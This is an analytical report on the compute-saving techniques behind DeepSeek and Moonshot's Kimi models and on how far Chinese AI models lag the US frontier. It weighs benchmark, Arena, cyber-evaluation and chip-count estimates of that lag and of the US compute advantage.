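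In a controlled comparison, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes, the larger with over 200 billion parameters, in both 8-bit and 16-bit precision for about a trillion tokens each. The loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training, which is no more than random variation between runs. The theoretical maximum gain from 8-bit precision is a doubling of speed for the multiplications alone, so the whole run gained less.

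V4 and K3 use only 4 bits for some of their parameters. So far this saves memory more than computation. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

### Sending data while computing

DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer of V3 over 64 chips in eight servers, which means tokens have to travel to their experts and back. The chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing, so DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets each chip compute on one batch of text while data from another is travelling. Perfect overlap would nearly double the speed of training.

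The H800's export-compliant design caused only part of this problem. According to DeepSeek's hardware paper, the H800's links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. Links between servers are much slower than either, which also limits developers with H100s. In V3's cluster, the usable speeds were about 160 gigabytes a second within a server and 50 between servers.

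DeepSeek designed the routing around those two speeds. Each token can go to experts on at most four servers. It crosses the slow links once per server, then travels over the faster internal links to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek also saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits single multiplications across several chips and relies heavily on the link speed that the H800 lacks.

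DeepSeek says that the overlap can hide the communication completely, but this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that V3's chips ran at about 23 percent of their peak. The overlap also required 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication instead of training. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters so that it can feed in data from both ends, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this two-way design later turned out to be unnecessary.

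For V4, DeepSeek split the experts into small waves, so that computation on one wave can start while the next is still receiving its data. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, general inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong software that lacked this feature, and delay-sensitive tasks ran up to 1.96 times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that, for V4 Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep data transfers from slowing about 6.1 trillion operations a second. Links faster than this ratio requires bring little benefit.

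### Multi-token prediction

V3 has an extra module that predicts the token after the next one, which gives the model more to learn from in the same text. DeepSeek took the idea from work at Meta in 2024.

DeepSeek trained two models with the module and two without it, on identical data. In the larger pair, with 229 billion parameters, the module raised the score on a programming test from 44.5 to 53.7 percent. Prediction of ordinary text hardly changed, moving from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte, and the general knowledge score fell slightly. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because training the extra module takes additional compute.

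The developer can remove the module before inference, so that it adds no computation, or keep it to speed up text generation. If kept, the module predicts an extra token and the main model checks it, so each step can produce up to two tokens instead of one.

### GRPO, the training method behind R1

The hard part of reinforcement learning, the stage that turned V3 into R1, is deciding how much credit an answer deserves. A model learns little from answering an easy question correctly, so correct answers to hard questions should be reinforced more strongly. PPO, a widely used method that OpenAI published in 2017, uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well the first is likely to do. The critic is usually about as large as the first model and also has to be trained.

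In 2024 DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics. GRPO does without the critic by comparing several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to one question.
2. Each answer gets a reward r, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not.
3. The method calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

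A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Limits on the size of each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

If the model writes 16 answers and four are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are correct, a correct answer's advantage is only 0.58, because correct answers were more common. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

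GRPO drops the critic, which halves the number of parameters in training if the critic would have been as large as the model. But the model has to write many answers to every question, and some of that work is wasted on questions that are too easy or too hard. R1's success is some evidence for GRPO, but it also depended on the quality of V3. DeepSeek still found the method good enough to keep for V4. It used GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model on what the specialists had learned.

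### Sparse and compressed attention

Reasoning models and agents work with very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process because standard attention compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. In its 2025 and 2026 models, DeepSeek focused on reducing this computation.

DeepSeek V3.2 introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small "indexer" first gives every earlier token s a rough relevance score for the current token t:

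I(t, s) = Σ_h w(t, h) × ReLU(q(t, h) · k(s))

Here q and k are short versions of the query and key, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and w is the weight of each indexer head. The model then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but each score takes far less computation than full attention.

V4 reduces the number of cache entries that attention has to process. In some layers, it merges each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry, then applies sparse attention to the merged entries. In other layers, it merges much larger groups and attends to all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most for predicting the next one.

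*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's operations and 10 percent of its cache to produce one more token. The smaller V4 Flash needs 10 percent of V3.2's operations and 7 percent of its cache. V4's cache is about one-fiftieth the size it would be with the common version of grouped-query attention.

DeepSeek estimated these savings from the models' designs, and they apply only to very long texts. In short texts, attention accounts for little of the computation, and the number of active parameters matters most. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion, so V4 Pro needs about a third more operations per token for a short question. The estimates also don't measure how much the compression reduces accuracy. V4 did well on tests with long texts, but it also differs from V3.2 in size, data and training, so those results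 don't isolate the effect of compression.

### Kimi's linear attention

Moonshot took a different approach to long texts. Linear attention does not keep a growing cache of keys and values. It stores everything it has read in a table of fixed size, S, so each new token costs the same however long the text is. Multiplying S by a key should return the value that belongs to it. With a rule called DeltaNet, the model updates the table after each token:

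S_new = S_old − β (S_old k − v) kᵀ

The part in brackets is the difference between the value the table returns for key k and the correct value v. The update reduces that error, and β controls how strongly. Without this correction, old and new information would accumulate and become mixed together. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, also makes old contents fade gradually. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) lets different parts of the table fade at different speeds.

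A fixed-size table cannot preserve every detail of a million tokens, so K3 mixes the two kinds of attention. According to SGLang, an open-source project for running language models, K3 has 69 layers with KDA and 24 with MLA. Moonshot chose this ratio of about three to one by experiment. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) recounts that, with the same training compute, three to one gave the best results and one to one came close.

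KDA has some of the best evidence among these techniques. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, that used KDA in three of every four layers and MLA in the rest. They compared it with a model that used MLA throughout and was trained with the same recipe. Each run was 1.4 trillion tokens long, according to SGLang's *Kimi Linear*. The mixed model did better on every task tested, used up to 75 percent less cache, and generated text up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens. The cache saving is as expected, since KDA removes the growing cache from three-quarters of the layers. It is less certain that the gain in quality holds in K3, which has about 35 times as many active parameters.

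The memory savings are also smaller in daily use. A service normally saves its work on a conversation so that it does not have to reread the text when the user continues. An ordinary cache is easy to reuse because the system can cut it off at any token. A KDA table blends the tokens together, so the system has to save copies of it along the way. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a popular program for running models, saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Memory use therefore still grows with the length of the text.

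### Connections between layers

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads that total. Every earlier layer has the same weight, so the contribution of any one layer gets diluted as the model gets deeper. K3 uses attention residuals, which let each layer choose how much to take from each earlier one. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer l is:

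a_l = Σ_i α_(l,i) v_i

where v_i is the output of an earlier layer (or, for i = 0, the original token) and the weights α add up to 1. The weights depend on how well each output matches a query that the layer has learned. Storing the outputs of all 93 layers and moving them between chips would be expensive, so K3 groups the layers into eight blocks and adds up the outputs within each block.

According to SemiAnalysis, the block version makes training 1.25 times as compute-efficient as it is with ordinary connections, and the extra work slows training by about 4 percent. However, *DepthBench* (2026), an outside test, found that models with the block version stopped benefiting from extra layers at some point, which may be a drawback.

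DeepSeek changed the same part of the transformer in V4. Its version keeps several running totals in parallel and mixes them at every layer, under a mathematical constraint that stops the totals from growing out of control. *DepthBench* raises a concern about this design too, because repeated mixing pushes the totals towards a plain average.

### Muon and K3's 2.5-fold gain

An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions do not dominate it. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Muon outperformed AdamW with the same compute and model size. Muon can make large training runs unstable, so Moonshot limited how large certain attention values can grow. DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4.

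Moonshot claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. In a summary of its technical report, it credits the combined effect of KDA, attention residuals, the new expert design and "refined training and data recipes", so better data may account for much of the gain. If attention residuals contribute a factor of 1.25 and the gains multiply, everything else together contributes a factor of two. Outsiders cannot easily check how much each change contributed, partly because Moonshot had not disclosed the training data at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

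### Where the techniques came from and who can copy them

Few of the techniques answer a limit of the chips that Chinese developers had to use, and most build on earlier work in the West:

| Technique | Specific hardware limit | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | None | Google, from 2017 |
| Multi-head latent attention | None | DeepSeek's own, a change to Google's transformer |
| 8-bit training | Imprecise addition on Hopper chips | Research on low-precision training, including Nvidia's |
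| DualPipe and the four-server limit | Slow links, partly specific to the H800 | Earlier pipeline methods, including one from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon |
| Multi-token prediction | None | Meta, 2024 |
| GRPO | None | OpenAI's PPO, 2017 |
| Sparse and compressed attention | None | DeepSeek's own, using Google's multi-query attention |
| Kimi Delta Attention | None | Gated DeltaNet, from MIT and Nvidia |
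| Attention residuals | None | Moonshot's own, a change to standard residual connections |
| Muon | None | Keller Jordan and collaborators in the US, 2024 |

Only the avoidance of tensor parallelism and parts of the routing compensate for what the export rules removed from the H800. The fix for 8-bit addition would be just as useful on an H100. The other techniques reduce the compute that any developer needs, so US companies with more chips can benefit from them too. Chinese and Western research also overlap. For example, Songlin Yang, who helped create Gated DeltaNet at MIT, is an author of *Kimi Linear*.

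DeepSeek and Moonshot have published their designs and much of the software that makes them fast, and each has borrowed from the other. K2 used MLA and an expert design similar to V3's. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's method of balancing experts to V3 too. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it replaces all 24 of K3's MLA layers with a version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

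Other developers have copied the designs almost exactly. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for a South Korean government project. Like V3, it has 61 layers, 7,168 numbers per token, MLA, one shared expert and a router that chooses eight of 256 others. It takes its number of attention heads from Kimi K2. Another developer adopted attention residuals within months for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). These developers did not have to pay for the experiments that produced the designs, but they still needed their own training data and enough chips for the final run.

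## How far behind the US frontier Chinese models are

Compute-saving techniques weaken the argument only if the resulting models are nearly as capable as American ones. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, as the argument's first premise predicts. The size of the lead is less certain. Estimates from 2026 include two to three months, five months, eight months, 2.7 percent and 3 percent. They differ mostly because they use different tests and units.

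### Backward and forward lag

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The first requires only past data, while the second is a forecast. If both sides improve at a steady rate, the two lags are:

backward lag = gap in ability / leader's speed

forward lag = gap in ability / follower's speed

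If the leader is 10 points ahead and gains 20 points a year, it passed the follower's level six months ago. If the follower gains 10 points a year, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level. This six-month backward lag can also shrink because the leader has sped up, even while the gap in ability stays the same.

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a US model rarely has exactly the same score as a Chinese one. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) therefore estimated the lag in two ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The first method gives a range for the lag, using the release dates of the US frontier models that scored just below and just above the Chinese model. The second compares trend lines fitted to each country's best models.

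### How CAISI and Epoch AI estimate ability

Both organisations use item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version CAISI uses, the probability that a model solves a task is:

p = sigmoid(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at the task. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded successes and failures.

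The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty, δ, cancels out of the ratio of their odds of solving it, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its ratings so that a model rated 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task.

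The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

Both methods summarise a model's ability in a single number. That works well if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything. For a model that is excellent at web design and poor at hacking, the number depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluators included.

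### DeepSeek V4: two months or eight

In CAISI's evaluation of V4, the measured gap depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own set, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months.

The results varied widely by subject:

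| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
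| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

V4 matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but every other model, including the small GPT-5.4 mini, nearly matched it too, so these scores cannot show which model is ahead. V4 fell furthest behind on the first three benchmarks, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

CAISI has an interest in US models doing well, and it built the hacking and PortBench tests itself. PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot rerun it, but it is also harder to game because developers cannot train on its questions. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running V4 properly.

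The weighting is easier to criticise. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, so the three mathematics contests, where V4 came close to GPT-5.5, together counted for a fifth of the total, while the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 each counted for a fifth. A different weighting would have produced a shorter lag. CAISI also had to estimate V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

Even so, Epoch's index, which no government runs, produced a similar result. V4 scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. Bias at CAISI is therefore unlikely to explain the eight-month gap it estimated, at least for V4.

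V4 may not have been China's best model, however. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Epoch gave a slightly higher score to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before V4. The margins of error for the two models' scores overlap.

### The lag since R1

Epoch AI's most-quoted figure is an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It calculated this from data up to the end of 2025, before V4 and K3. Its later scores make it possible to apply the range method to individual releases:

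| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | US models just below and above | Backward lag | Points behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 months | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7 to 7.2 months | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 to 6.4 months | 7.6 |
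| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5 to 10.4 months | 12.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 5.2 |

R1 came closest to the US frontier in both months and points. The lag in months then grew until K3 reduced it, so the gap did not narrow steadily. K3 was fewer months behind than K2 Thinking but more points behind, because the US frontier had started rising faster. The frontier rose 11.4 points between October 2025 and April 2026, or about 21 points a year.

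The same effect explains an odd result for open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points between January and May 2026. At the usual 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months. The blogger thezvi likewise wrote in *On Kimi K3* that K3's lag was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

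These figures are approximate. Epoch's 90 percent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of roughly four to seven months.

### Kimi K3

The strongest claims that China had caught up followed K3's launch. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the next day, relied largely on Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there at building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

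Moonshot's own tests support a narrower claim. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agents. None tested hacking, biology, chemistry or very long texts, and there was little advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Moonshot left out, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

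Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Those models had come out 49 and 37 days earlier, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. But agents and short coding tasks make up 58 percent of that index, and scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. On the broader ECI, scaling01 estimated from preliminary results that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch's own ECI score later placed K3 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as well. thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six.

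For the forward lag, scaling01 chose the level of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. The analyst estimated its ECI score at about 161 and extended several trend lines to find out when a Chinese model would match it:

| Trend line | Date it reaches 161 | Time after Mythos Preview's release |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months |
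| Zhipu AI | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months |
| China's best models | 7 March 2027 | 11 months |

The last column counts from Mythos's release in April. When Moonshot released K3 in July, it had only about five months left to wait, so the nine-month figure doesn't mean that K3 was twice as far behind as the backward lag suggests.

Others made similar forecasts in June. 华尔街见闻's *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？* (2026) collected predictions of when a Chinese model would reach Fable's level. One independent researcher expected it in November or December 2026, and Elon Musk expected it in the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu AI, thought it would not take that long. Musk added that catching up on benchmarks is easier than in real usefulness.

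Results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 fit Musk's caution. On FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4, compared with 75.1 for Opus 4.8. On the harder SWE-Marathon, it scored 13, compared with 26 for Opus 4.8.

### The cyber tests of K3

The most detailed independent tests of K3 measured hacking ability. CAISI ran them with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

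The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web-page code. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, with credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32 percent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never reached the final stage, running arbitrary code on the target. The best US models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. If K3's true success rate were above about 7 percent, it would very likely have succeeded at least once in 41 attempts, so chance cannot explain the difference.

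The second test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the top two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

K3's one complete attack matters for security because anyone can download the model's weights, and the only released models that had completed the attack before were four closed US models. But the network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

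UK AISI and CAISI described the results as preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. They also switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do. Ordinary customers get less from the US models than these scores suggest.

Neither test gives a lag in months, but AISI had estimated one for earlier Chinese models. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) described that estimate shortly before the K3 results. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese models were catching up. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but AISI made the measurements.

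Across these tests, Chinese models generally come closest to US models on short questions with clear answers and fall furthest behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. In late 2025, for example, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5, but solved 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5. Possible explanations for the pattern include distillation and tuning to public tests.

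### What a gap of 3 percent means

Stanford's 2026 AI Index said the gap between the best US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the US model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes that figure and a newer one of 3 percent. These percentages can't be compared directly with the eight-month gap, which measures time.

The AI Index figure comes from Arena ratings. The best models there score somewhere around 1,450 to 1,500, and 2.7 percent is 39 points. The ratings work much like chess ratings, so the chance that a person prefers the US model's answer is:

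1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People preferred the US model about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap between the models' ratings means very little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anyone's preferences.

CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 at 800, a gap of 460 points. With odds tripling every 200 points, the US model's odds of solving a given task are higher by a factor of:

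3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and 58 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves one time in ten. In both cases, GPT-5.5's odds of success are twelve times V4's. Since V4 performed like GPT-5, the US frontier made the same gain in about eight months.

Both results can be right. Many Arena questions are easy enough for either model to answer well, so users often choose between the answers based on style. CAISI's tasks include many that weaker models fail. The Arena result may be more relevant to a customer with ordinary questions.

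The 3 percent figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the scores behind it. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Bloomberg's measure of the gap between US and Chinese models fell from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) puts it at 6 percent in June. The Chinese models did improve, but this kind of gap also shrinks as scores approach 100, even if the difference in ability stays the same. For example, if the US model always has twice the Chinese model's odds of success, the Chinese model scores 43 percent when the US model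 scores 60 percent, a gap of 29 percent by Bloomberg's method. When the US model reaches 90 percent, the Chinese model scores 82 percent and the gap is only 9 percent.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against tracking the lag with one fixed set of tests, arguing that each benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI. Once the leaders have nearly mastered a benchmark, followers can catch up on it while the leaders move on to harder work.

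### After Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

China Daily published its article on 9 October 2026, a month before the latest US models came out. The newspaper is state-owned, but the article is less one-sided than its headline. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the lag at two to three months, without giving a method. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models were still weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools.

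The new US releases widened the gap again. Epoch AI scored Fable 5.2 at 174 in its 11 November newsletter, nearly 17 points above K3. The US frontier had gained about 11.5 points in the five months since Fable 5, roughly twice its earlier pace. If Moonshot kept improving by 13.8 points a year, as scaling01 estimated in July, it would reach 174 around October 2027, 11 months after Fable 5.2. This projection is rough because Chinese developers may also speed up. The current gap is probably smaller than 17 points, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have both released newer models than K3.

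A test gives a clearer comparison when even the best models score well below the maximum. For GDPx, SemiAnalysis and 14 data companies wrote 206 difficult tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2. Among models from other developers, the two best were Google's, at 10.9 and 10.1 percent, so no Chinese model on the list scored above 10.1 percent.

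By Bloomberg's method, the gap on GDPx is at least 48 percent, less than two months after the report of 3 percent. Percentages understate gaps on easy tests and exaggerate them on hard ones, but the US lead is also larger on the harder test when measured in odds, at least 2.1-fold on GDPx compared with about 1.2-fold on LiveBench. The US scores would have been higher if safety filters had not blocked some of the tasks. Google was well behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite having enormous amounts of compute, so compute alone does not determine the ranking.

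On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Because this was a warning about the future, it does not contradict the five months measured for K3 in July. The lag also grows between releases. US models had reached K3's level of ability about five months before K3 came out and almost nine months before Fable 5.2 arrived. If K3 was still counted as China's best model in November, the lag was nearly nine months by then.

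### Token use, practical work and unreleased models

Some critics think even the longer estimates understate the US lead, partly because of token use. thezvi points out that K3's benchmark scores all come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol do on similar tests. CAISI limited token use on its agent tests by giving every model the same budget, such as a million tokens (weighted by type) for each PortBench task. A larger budget might have changed the ranking.

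thezvi also expects K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. That is plausible given its uneven scores, but benchmarks can flatter US models as well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of its index.

Comparing release dates also leaves out the time that US developers have models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before outside organisations and 15 weeks before the release of Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model derived from it. A lag counted from Fable 5's public release misses up to three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. Chinese developers also wait between finishing a model and releasing it, and the delays would cancel out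 if both sides waited equally long. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the US adds about a month to the true lag, but there is little public evidence on how long Chinese developers wait.

Whether to count unreleased models depends on the purpose of the comparison, since they can speed up a developer's own research but bring in no customers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present lag is the wrong measure for governments considering a slowdown. Part of China's capability comes from its own chips, data and researchers, and part from American chips and models. The lag that would remain if US developers slowed down depends on how large each part is, and none of these tests can separate the two.

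## How large the US compute advantage is

Chinese developers have mostly stayed within a year of the US frontier, and the compute argument's second premise is that they did so with far less compute. Estimates of the US advantage range from about 3:1 to about 10:1. They differ partly because "compute advantage" can refer to the chips a country has accumulated, the chips it adds each year, the chips one developer can use, or the chips in a single training run.

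The ratio for a single training run is the least certain, because US developers rarely publish the compute behind their models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, while *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the largest US training runs of that period at about 100,000. That is nearly 50 to 1, but DeepSeek chose V3's size. CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match a 100,000-chip run if it gathered them in one place.

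### Converting chips to a common unit

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the method, which compares each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed / H100's peak speed)

China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of its AI compute, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

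A count of computing power based on chips' peak speeds overstates what China's Huawei chips can do. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI analysis (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), lists the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C as 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 76 percent of an H100's. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached only about 60 percent of an H100's performance.

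The same method understates the value of some other chips in China. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, and McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the newer H200 has over six times its processing power. But the H20 has fast memory, and generating text depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read the model's parameters. An H20 is therefore worth more for inference than its low rating in H100-equivalents suggests.

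The unit can also understate the newest American chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold while the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes selling advanced chips to China, estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were 1.5 times as good as the older H200 for training and one to five times as good for inference. No single ratio can therefore describe both training and inference.

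### Estimates of the national ratio

In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026), the Institute for Progress forecast that the United States would have about eight times China's compute at the end of 2026. Other recent estimates are similar. Epoch AI estimated in October that the US had 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022, about seven times China's share. Epoch relied mainly on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency) also gives a ratio of roughly seven, and Parrack (2026) uses nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

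CSIS's much lower ratio comes from a forecast that the US would have 14.3 million chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. The forecast counts every chip equally, whatever its speed. It also assumes that Huawei would supply 1.9 million chips over 2024 and 2025, about three times as many as other estimates imply. Correcting either problem would raise the ratio.

| Comparison | US to China | Source |
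|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, end of 2025 (forecast) | 3 to 1 | CSIS |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | about 7 to 1 | Epoch AI, reported by 何 |
| National compute, end of 2026 (forecast) | about 8 to 1 | Institute for Progress |
| National compute, October 2026 | about 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Five largest developers on each side, end of 2026 (forecast) | about 10 to 1 | Institute for Progress |
| One leading US developer and a Chinese counterpart | about 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |

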